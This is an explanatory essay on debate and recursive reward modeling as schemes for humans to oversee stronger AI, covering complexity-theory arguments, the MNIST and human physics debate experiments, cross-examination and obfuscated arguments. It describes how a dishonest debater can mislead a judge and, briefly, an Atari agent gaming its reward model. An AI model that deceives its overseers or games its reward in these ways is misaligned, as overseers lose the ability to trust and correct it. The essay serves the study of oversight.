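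Under these assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed long before the AI proposal that a judge who knows the question and uses random numbers needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also counts the bits of the question and allows no random numbers. It proves that on the order of $\log n$ bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, where $n$ is the length of the question.

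In this method, Alice writes out a whole calculation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check that gate. This assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. A person who misread one of the 20 bits would check the wrong gate.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, then used it as the judge without further training. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, up to a total of four or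 six, and the judge then scored the digits from those pixels.

The debaters needed no training. They chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of the game and favours moves that tend to lead to wins. They ran 10,000 trial continuations for each move and had full access to the judge's network, so their play was probably close to optimal.

In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits the debaters had named. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each picture and counted the honest debater as the winner only if it beat all nine. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge's network favoured any wrong digit at the end.

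| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment accounts for much of the improvement. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit fits the revealed pixels, so the honest debater has to rule out all nine wrong digits with its own two or three pixels. Against a committed liar, it has to rule out only one at a time. Commitment matters in the prime debate for the same reason, since Alice could otherwise avoid losing by revising her earlier numbers once Bob had cornered her.

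The lies that still worked mostly involved particular digits. The dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The experiment tests a different limitation from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, $H$ sees the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it. Recognizing a digit takes little computation, but the judge in the experiment could not see most of the picture. Irving and colleagues deliberately replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" because they had no systems that could outthink a human judge on an interesting task. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, though they could choose one misleadingly, whereas statements in ordinary language can be false.

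A later version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, added a comparison with a single adviser who names an answer and picks all the evidence for it. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in each picture. With a fixed judge and advisers playing at full strength, answers chosen for debate were right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the single adviser's, across six versions of three image collections. However, averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells did almost as well as debate, trailing it by at most 2.9 points.

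When the experimenters trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would see, debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared. On MNIST, with a judge who knew which digit the adviser was defending, the single adviser's answer was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best form of debate. The experimenters concluded that the opponent had mainly kept the adviser away from rare selections of cells that happened to fool a fixed judge. This effect is useful but doesn't depend on the complexity argument. They suggest that arguments may help more when the judge lacks computing power than when it lacks evidence. The original result is therefore weak support for the theorem's relevance, despite the high accuracy it reported.

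Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two debaters see a photograph, and one argues that it shows a cat, the other a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel to the judge, but the judge can also learn from claims that go unchallenged. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it, so he concedes the point if he doesn't. They ran no formal trial, but they report that the honest player tended to win in informal games at OpenAI, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar time to invent details.

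### From an algorithm to a human judge

Theorem 1 belongs in the "theorem" grade because its assumptions are explicit. The step from $H$ to a human judge is an analogy, as Irving and colleagues say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also describes the link to PSPACE as a promising analogy. Irving and colleagues conclude from the analogy that, at least in theory, only the models' capacity and training need limit what debate can do, not the supervision. This holds for an error-free judge chosen to fit the problem, but the quality of human supervision is in doubt.

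The first worry discussed in "AI safety via debate" is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The paper takes the PSPACE argument to indicate that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate in practice, and it raises the question of whether people are above that threshold. But the theorem contains no such threshold, because its judge is always right. In the prime debate, a single error can decide the outcome. Suppose the judge is reliable about every number up to $2^{200}$ except one, which she wrongly believes to be prime. Alice can add one to the count of every range that contains this number. Bob can then dispute only correct counts or counts that lead to the judge's mistake, and Alice wins either way. Optimal play therefore gives the answer that follows from the judge's beliefs, even when some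 of them are false.

The proposed remedies are mostly practical, such as taking a majority vote of several judges, training people to judge better, or finding out which kinds of questions they judge badly. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and convinces them that the question is too hard to settle. This gives debaters an alternative to misleading the judge, but it would be useless if they could always win by pleading ignorance.

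Another worry is whether a person can follow the debate at all. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow their dispute to one inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. In theory this is enough, and the judge doesn't need to keep the whole debate in mind, because debate can still solve any problem in PSPACE if each check involves only a few neighbouring statements. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and they ask whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand.

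Many real arguments also have no single faulty step, because they combine several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. In the online discussion, another commenter objected that even an honest, well-calibrated Alice will be too confident about some points and not confident enough about others, so Bob can look for the worst case and attack only that. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

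The commenter also pointed out that the number or length of the statements in the theorem has to grow with the size of the question and the answer. A debate about a whole novel or a large program might need impractically many rounds. If the rules keep debates short, they favour answers that are easy to defend briefly, such as a small, fast program over a well-designed one. Irving accepted that this bias exists but said one could also call it a bias towards answers we can be confident of.

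The halving method works when each state of a simulation determines the next, but it can fail when the process is random. Suppose Alice claims that 1,000 fair coin flips all came up heads. Bob can narrow the dispute to one flip, but the judge will find nothing wrong with a coin landing heads, even though the full sequence has a probability of one in $2^{1000}$. Fixing all the random choices as part of the question would preserve the theorem, although Irving and colleagues doubt that a practical system could learn to play the resulting game. They left open how to debate such questions naturally. Theorems from 2023 onwards allow for judgements that involve chance.

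All of this assumes optimal play, which no trained system will achieve. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not mislead the judge on purpose, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Training could also cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest, lose their skill at refuting lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that has gone back to lying. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles in other games, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge on optimal play.

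## November 2018: Recursive reward modeling makes the claim an assumption

Six months after Irving and colleagues based debate on a claim about lying, Jan Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind based a scheme directly on the checking claim, which they stated as a numbered assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* addresses how to make an agent act as its user intends when nobody can write down a formula for success. Unlike computer games, tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't come with a score.

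### Learning a reward from feedback

In reward modeling, the user gives feedback on what the agent does, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback. The agent learns by trial and error to get a high score from the reward model. Both networks train at the same time.

The user only has to judge results. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike says he can tell from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, though he can't do one himself. The user also doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions led to success. The agent can therefore find solutions that no person would have demonstrated, such as the 37th move that turned a game in favor of DeepMind's AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

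The same freedom lets an agent exploit mistakes in the reward model. In the Atari game Hero, an agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The reward model predicted a hit and gave a reward, but the shot missed. A user who keeps giving feedback during training can correct this if she can see that the shot missed.

### Assumption 2

Leike and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" for many tasks people want agents to do. They suggest that "easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something analogous to difficulty in complexity theory.

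Evaluation can be easier in one of these senses but not in another. Checking a long calculation, for example, may take as much labour as doing it, but none of the insight needed to choose the method. Labour is the simplest to measure. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a project that Leike and Christiano managed at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons between two summaries of a passage three times as fast as they collected summaries written by people. This supports Assumption 2 for one task and one meaning of "easier".

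The paper presents Assumption 2 as an assumption that could turn out to be false. Stated as fact, it would be a slogan, because "for many tasks" doesn't specify a class of tasks. Some later versions are less careful. Leike's slides for the talk *Scalable agent alignment* (2019) give the assumption in full and then shorten it to "Evaluation is easier than behavior". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps the claim conditional, but *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "widely-accepted observation" that verification is easier than generation.

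### Yes-or-no questions and explanations

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 2 fails for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is the right answer can also answer the question, so judging an answer is no easier than giving one. They suggest also asking the agent for an explanation, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

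Sometimes an explanation makes an answer easier to check. Suppose the question is whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, known as the Hamiltonian cycle problem. A bare "yes" is hard to judge, but the agent can explain it with a witness, which here is a list of the towns in the order visited. The user can then check that a road joins each town to the next.

A "no" is easy to explain on some maps. For example, if a town has only one road, a traveller who arrives there has to leave the way she came. But if NP differs from co-NP, no form of short, easily checked explanation works for every map that lacks a round trip. The repair then fails on some maps, however capable the agent is.

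Supervisors often face questions of this kind, such as whether a program is free of security holes. An agent can always write something that reads like an explanation, and the user may confirm every statement in it without learning whether it omitted a hole. Interactive proofs and debates can settle some claims that something doesn't exist, but they need a verifier who asks questions or an opponent who objects, and a single written explanation involves neither.

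An experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to testing the repair. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to 32 graduates. Some answered directly, others first read two worked solutions by other participants, and others also read two reviews of those solutions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%. The second round of reviewing took about as much total effort as having five people answer independently, and a majority vote of five was right 82% of the time. Across five sets of questions, the second round beat this vote by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points. Explanations therefore helped, though sometimes only slightly. But the people who wrote them were trying to be right, and an agent trained on the user's approval might learn to write explanations that merely persuade.

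### Agents that help to evaluate agents

Some outcomes are too long or too technical for a user to judge without help. In recursive reward modeling, the user first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task she can judge herself. At each later step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps her evaluate agent $A_k$, for example by summarizing data, supplying background information or interpreting $A_k$'s internals. $A_{k-1}$ doesn't have to do $A_k$'s task, but helping to evaluate $A_k$ must be simpler than that task and belong to a narrower domain.

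One example in the paper is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user would have to read the whole book to judge it unaided. With helpers, she gets a plot summary, a spelling and grammar check, an account of how the characters develop and an assessment of the prose. Leike and colleagues call each of these tasks "strictly simpler" than writing the novel, because each covers one aspect and produces much less text. But a user who has not read the novel cannot tell whether even a short plot summary is accurate, so she has to train the summarizer on books she knows or get help with judging the summaries too.

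The other main example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper checks whether the agent did the experiments correctly and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. Leike and colleagues say that writing a stellar paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but that assessing a result is often much easier and peer reviewers do it routinely. In his slides, Leike reduced the review to a checklist of whether the paper is well written and novel and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. He later made a similar argument for having AI do alignment research.

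Peer review shows that reviewing a paper usually takes less work than writing one, but not that reviewers catch most errors. Reviewers also haven't faced authors who learned, over many thousands of attempts, what reviewers accept.

The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts, and the paper warns her not to leave anything out. If no helper assesses some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may change that aspect in any direction that raises its score. In the interview, Leike describes an agent that designs computer chips, with one helper to report on speed and another on heat. If those were the only helpers, a fast, cool chip that broke after a week would still score well.

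The claim that a list of criteria is complete also has no obvious short witness, although naming a missing criterion refutes it. The paper therefore suggests training one agent to propose a division and another to point out omissions. Leike expected human experts to write the divisions at first, for perhaps three to five levels. He told the Future of Life Institute that the scheme was probably a poor fit for moral philosophy, because people have little hard evidence to base their feedback on at the bottom level.

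### The analogy with quantifiers

Leike and colleagues call their comparison with complexity theory an analogy. In the single-agent case, the agent proposes a behaviour $x$ and the user accepts or rejects it. If $\varphi(x)$ means that the user accepts $x$, the agent's task is to show that $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$ is true by finding such an $x$. This task has the form of an NP problem if $x$ has at most polynomial length and the user can check it in polynomial time.

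The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. On a map with 60 towns, the user has to look up 60 roads to check a proposed round trip, while there are about $7 \times 10^{79}$ possible round trips. In this analogy, the agent takes the place of the imaginary machine that guesses a correct witness whenever one exists.

Adding a helper gives $\exists x\, \forall y\, \varphi(x,y)$. Agent $A_2$ proposes $x$, agent $A_1$ responds with $y$, and the user judges $x$ using $y$. Each additional helper adds a quantifier, as each additional statement does in debate.

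In the online discussion of Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post that announced the paper, a reader asked why a helper should correspond to "for all". To get "for all", $A_1$ has to look for the $y$ that does the most damage to $x$, so that $x$ succeeds only if it would survive every possible $y$. If $A_1$ instead picks a $y$ that helps the user see the merits of $x$, the formula is $\exists x\, \exists y\, \varphi(x,y)$. This is still a problem in NP, with $x$ and $y$ together as the witness, so the helper has not extended what the user can supervise.

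Leike's reply describes this kind of helper. One agent proposes a plan, the other names its largest weakness, and the user decides how serious the weakness is. The second agent wins if the plan fails. Leike noted the similarity to debate.

He also co-authored Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which concludes that the help needed to climb the polynomial hierarchy is "inherently critique-like". A spelling checker that looks for errors fits this description, but a plot summary or a report on a chip's temperature does not. The analogy therefore leaves out much of the help in the recursive reward modeling paper's examples.

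In the same discussion, Christiano offered a reading that allows a cooperative helper. Finding the action that maximizes an arbitrary reward function is NP-complete, and if the reward function can consult an oracle for NP, the problem moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Here the helper is the oracle, and the user asks it whether a plan has a flaw that she would recognize. She can check any flaw the helper names, but she has to trust it when it reports none.

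Christiano called the analogy loose because training does not find the best action at each step. The quantifier "for all" corresponds to a critic who never misses a flaw. Results from Saunders and colleagues give an idea of how far a trained critic was from that in 2022. People looking for a flaw deliberately hidden in a summary found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with a model's critiques.

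### From P ≠ NP to ordinary tasks

Leike and colleagues draw two "insights" from the analogy. One is that the widespread belief that P ≠ NP supports Assumption 2.

P ≠ NP is about tasks for which the user already has a fast, reliable test. She can test a proposed round trip by looking up roads. For the fantasy novel, $\varphi$ is her judgement of whether the book is good, and Assumption 2 was supposed to settle whether that judgement is easy. The argument relies on ordinary tasks having a fast, reliable test, as the round trip does, but the paper gives no reason to think they do.

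Even when there is a good test, P ≠ NP guarantees that finding an answer is harder than checking it only in the worst case, which is as hard for the agent as for the user. A trained network is also an efficient program, and if P ≠ NP, no efficient program finds a round trip on every map that has one. On the maps where it fails, the user has no answer to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, and argues that research on supervision should centre on learning. Only tasks that an agent can learn to do call for a supervisor, and P ≠ NP does not imply that checking is easier than finding for any of them. An agent may be able to search a million times longer than a person, but how much this helps depends on the task.

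If P equalled NP through a practical algorithm, a computer could quickly find any answer it could quickly check, and Assumption 2 would be much weaker as a claim about computation. The belief that P ≠ NP removes this worry, but it supports the assumption only by analogy, which is weak evidence.

### Quantifiers without bounds

The other insight is that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. Leike and colleagues take this to suggest that recursive reward modeling can cover "a very general space of tasks". They are right about mathematics, but they leave out a condition they stated a few lines earlier, that the quantifiers be polynomially bounded. In the round trip example, $x$ is a list of 60 towns, so its length is bounded, but mathematicians' quantifiers often range over all whole numbers, which can be arbitrarily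 long.

The statement that a certain computer program eventually halts has one quantifier: there is a number $t$ such that the program stops within $t$ steps. Counting quantifiers would put it on the same level as the round trip, with the agent proposing $t$ and the user running the program for $t$ steps. But no computable function of a program's length limits how large $t$ might be, so the check can take longer than any polynomial or exponential bound. No algorithm can decide in general which programs halt, whereas a computer with enough time can solve every problem in PSPACE.

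More quantifiers do not help. The twin prime conjecture states that for every number $n$ there is a larger prime $p$ such that $p+2$ is also prime. One agent could name $n$ and the other $p$. If the rules limit $n$ to a thousand digits, the exchange tests the conjecture only up to that size. Without a limit, the user may have to read numbers of any length, so she is no longer a polynomial-time evaluator.

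Mathematicians establish facts about infinitely many numbers by proving them. The claim "this statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines" has a bounded quantifier, and a computer can check such a proof quickly. A single agent that proposes proofs could therefore cover a good deal of mathematics without recursion. But this works only for statements with proofs of manageable length, however many quantifiers the statements have. The second insight fails even as an analogy because it omits the bound that made the user's check feasible. It also gives no reason to expect success with novels, which are not formal statements.

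### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues warn that success is not guaranteed and that their proposal is not a plan that achieves alignment when executed. For the recursive version, they name error accumulation as an important open question. They argue that if the errors stay bounded and reward modeling produces aligned agents, we could show that the whole series of agents is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction. The first agent would be aligned, and each aligned agent would help to produce the next.

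Whether errors stay bounded depends on how strongly a helper's mistakes affect the next agent. Suppose $A_1$ has an error rate of 2%, and every later agent has an error rate of 2% plus a fixed multiple of its helper's rate. With a multiple of 0.5, the rate never exceeds 4%, but with a multiple of 1.5, it reaches 98.5% by the eighth agent. The paper suggests ways to dampen errors, such as using several agents at once or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. In December 2019 Leike said that the recursive scheme was "only in the idea stage" and that his team had not done much work on error accumulation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later modelled each level as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and derived the best number of levels for given parameters.

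Wu and colleagues observed the problem in practice. Their models, based on GPT-3, summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who had not read the book judged each summary against the text it summarized. Wu and colleagues consider this a form of recursive reward modeling, because the earlier summaries help people judge the later ones.

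Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020. Readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but the average summary was much worse than one written by a person. Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which they attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal, and a person judging the next level up would have seen only the proposal.

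## 2019 to 2020: Larger complexity classes, then a limit on efficient debaters

While recursive reward modeling was still only an idea, a team at OpenAI began to test debate with people. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough, so people who understood some physics stood in for the models, with people who understood less acting as the supervisor. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described this work in *Writeup* in early 2020. They compared the supervisor's problem to hiring a physicist and paying her by how good her answers look to a layperson. She can earn just as much with lazy or wrong answers that look good. A model trained on human approval would face the same incentive.

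The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

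The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In theory, the honest debater steers the dispute towards the flaw in the other side's argument, but in practice the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with new ones.

The team therefore wrote stricter rules. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and can object to the other's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge assumes that at least one debater is honest, so a claim that both accept counts as true.

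### Cross-examination

The new rules exposed another problem. A statement short enough for the judge to read is often ambiguous, and a liar can wait for a challenge before choosing which meaning to defend. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then she has counted 5 twice in the total. When Bob disputes the second count, Alice can say that she meant to include 5, and when he disputes the addition, she can say that she meant to exclude it.

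Bob could clear this up with one question. That was harder in the physics debates, where "the displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone, to the ice with its air bubble, or to several other reasonable things. Explaining every meaning could take more text than the judge had time to read.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy outside the main debate and quote its answers to the judge. The copy does not know which branch of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the meaning that suits that branch. If Alice's copies always say "between" excludes 5, Bob disputes the number of primes. If they always say it includes 5, he disputes the addition. If their answers vary, he repeats the question until he can show the judge a contradiction.

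Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 how the idea arose. She had wanted debaters to write down at the start every claim they might need later, but an argument can branch in too many ways for that. Questioning a saved copy of a debater commits the debater to all those claims without anyone writing them down. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team suggested substitutes, such as a teammate who answers the question after seeing only the early part of the debate.

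### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the proof of Theorem 1, which shows that debate reaches PSPACE, Alice writes down snapshots of a program's memory. A program that runs for exponential time can fill exponential memory, and then a snapshot is too long to write down in the debate. Alice can only describe it loosely, and her description may fit exponentially many snapshots. Bob can no longer isolate the half of the run that contains the error, because each half may be correct for some snapshot that fits her description.

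Cross-examination lets Bob hold Alice to a snapshot that nobody writes down. Take a problem in NEXP, where a "yes" answer has an exponentially long witness. Picture the run of the program that checks the witness as a huge table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. The first row holds the question and the witness, and the last row should hold the answer "yes". The contents of any later cell depend only on three cells in the row above. The table is exponentially large, but a row number and a column number are short enough to write down. The debate could then go as follows:

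1. Alice claims that a witness exists.
2. Bob asks copies of Alice what certain cells contain. Each copy receives one question and does not know about the others.
3. Bob shows the judge a cell and the three cells above it whose contents break the program's rules.

If a witness exists, Alice's copies can answer from the correct table, and Bob will find no violation. If there is no witness, every table that ends in "yes" breaks a rule somewhere. Bob can predict what the copies would say about any cell, so he knows where the violation is, and the judge has only a few entries to check.

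In the theorem MIP = NEXP, the verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, and the separation between Alice's copies has much the same effect. The MIP verifier looks for inconsistencies with random tests, but in the debate Bob finds them, so he needs enough computing power to search an exponentially large table.

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither debater would want to change. A dishonest debater's copies must agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to the opponent, which is a copy of the same model. They thought this might make training unstable. The step from PSPACE to NEXP is therefore a result about ideal players, although they also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples.

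### Ranking proposals by complexity class

In July 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, applied this kind of analysis to many proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He treated the human $H$ as a polynomial-time algorithm that can question the model $M$ and get each answer in one step. $M$ may be arbitrarily powerful. By his definition, a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, $H$ has a strategy under which any model optimal for the training objective answers every instance correctly. Anyone who knew the model was optimal could then trust its answers, even if $H$ could not check them.

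Theorem 1 has this form, with optimal play in place of an optimal model. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a proposal could reach a larger complexity class than he had proved. Six days later he published a follow-up that raised three of the bounds.

| Proposal | First ranking | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a human directly | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
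| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modeling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, lies between PSPACE and NEXP. R contains every problem that a computer can decide given unlimited time and memory. Weak HCH is the tree of human copies without pointers. In approval-based amplification, $H$ rates the model's answers with the model's help. Market making, another of Hubinger's proposals, trains one model to predict what $H$ will conclude and a second to find arguments that change the prediction.

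The proof that weak HCH accesses EXP uses the same kind of table as the NEXP argument, but without a witness. To find what a cell contains after $t$ steps, a copy of $H$ asks other copies about the three relevant cells after $t-1$ steps and applies the program's rules to their answers. A copy asked about the first row reads the answer from the original question. Each copy does very little work, and even for a program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, the row and column numbers take only about 200 bits.

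The tree for that program has $2^{100}$ levels, more than recursion of polynomial depth allows. Irving and colleagues had matched that more limited form of amplification with PSPACE in 2018. Removing the depth limit provides most of the extra computational power, but it also makes the tree even harder for a trained model to imitate.

For still longer programs, $H$ cannot read even the row number. Strong HCH avoids this problem by using pointers. Each copy receives one pointer to everything in memory to the left of the program's current position and another to everything on the right. It opens only the cell it needs, carries out one step, and passes new pointers to the next copy. Because no copy has to read the whole memory or count the steps, the chain of copies can run any program that eventually stops, which is why strong HCH reaches R.

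None of this supports the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the proof for recursive reward modeling, the user works out her own answer with the model's help and then rewards the agent for matching it, so judging an answer takes as much work as producing one. The proof shows that recursive reward modeling can copy amplification, which does not depend on evaluation being easier.

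### What a result about optimal models is worth

The main objection, as a commenter on Hubinger's post put it, is that the existing safety arguments for these proposals are about optimal models, and no trained model will be optimal. An optimal model under these proposals would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do. The arguments therefore do not establish that the models people do train are safe.

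The commenter had to assume that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. After the follow-up, the argument no longer depends on this assumption for amplification or recursive reward modeling, because P differs from EXP by the time hierarchy theorem. Hubinger agreed with the gist and replied that the proposals would need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought the commenter was taking the complexity classes too literally. He rejected the premise that humans can solve everything in P, which would mean that machines limited to P could never do something that humans can't. A person can work out whether a logical formula with fewer than ten clauses can be satisfied, although the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. A complexity class limits how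 the work grows with the size of the problem, but people run out of time and memory at a particular size.

Another commenter gave the example of an AI that invents a new algorithm to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine. The AI does better than people, but the problem was always in P, and people had not written the program. Much of what a superhuman system can do may be of this kind, and a theorem about reaching PSPACE or EXP does not show whether a person could supervise such work.

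Shah nevertheless defended idealized proofs. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes prove that an algorithm would find the best policy if it had unlimited data, computation and model capacity. No real system has these, but Shah has more faith in a practical algorithm if it was derived from an algorithm with such a proof. It is reasonable to use Hubinger's results in this way too, because if a proposal rewarded wrong answers even with a perfect model, better training could not repair it.

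Shah was less impressed by how the new proofs worked. In them, $H$ runs a program one step at a time, which is not how he expected anyone to use amplification. By contrast, the debate proof narrows a disagreement to one point, as debaters are supposed to do in practice. Hubinger himself suggested reading his proofs as something like analogies, which give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory. A higher place in his table is therefore a poor reason to prefer a proposal, since it may only mean that the proof assumes a model further from anything that training could produce.

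### Which results survive an oracle

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 debate paper, argued that a result about interactive proofs is informative for AI safety only if it "relativizes", meaning that it still holds when every party can consult an oracle. He reasoned that human judgement behaves like an oracle.

IP = PSPACE fails this test, because its verifier has to rewrite the question as a polynomial. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a person could supervise a single AI system just by questioning it. MIP = NEXP fails for the same reason.

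Theorem 1 passes because the debaters choose ordinary statements and the judge evaluates them once at the end, with the oracle's help if needed. Cross-examination also passes, because the judge only compares a few entries of an ordinary table. Irving concludes that if human judgement is an oracle, competition between two debaters replaces the algebra used in the classical theorems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) starts from the same obstacle but proposes protocols that need only one prover.

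Irving's test also allows debaters with pointers, who can reach every decidable problem. He doesn't take that result seriously as a guide to practice, since no computer has unlimited memory. In a reply to a reader, he notes that the verifier's work stays polynomial while the provers may have to do an unbounded amount. He calls the test a heuristic and says passing it is necessary but not sufficient. An oracle can represent what people are able to judge, but it doesn't limit what the debaters can work out. By the end of 2020, experiments with human debaters had shown how much the debaters' own limits matter.

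### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the write-up of early 2020, Barnes reported that she had played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue in plausible steps that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the faulty step. The honest side could still appeal to perpetual motion, but then the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

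In a later version of the rules, a debater gives up a small part of her score to choose which claim the next round is about. If an honest debater knows where the flaw is, she wins those points back when she reaches it, while a dishonest debater who keeps changing the subject runs out of points. The team also screened judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

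In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that none of these rules solved the problem Barnes had met with the pipes, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has very few faulty steps among a great many sound ones. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

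The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step being right. A dishonest opponent can then say that it contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano drew less than half of an honest argument for one of their physics puzzles, and it already had about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

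### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number is not prime. Suppose Alice claims it is prime and Bob claims it isn't.

Bob runs a standard primality test, gets the result that RSA-2048 is composite, and offers a proof that the test is always right. Alice picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and $X$, and none between $X$ and the square root of RSA-2048. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. She chooses $X$ so that the smaller prime factor is equally likely to be above or below $X$.

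Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could find the factor in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly halving the range, and so solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve. If he guesses, he will almost certainly dispute a true claim.

Alice can copy Bob's defence by saying that his proof must contain a mistake, but that she can't tell where. Any step of Bob's proof that the judge checks will be correct, and so will nearly any step of Alice's argument.

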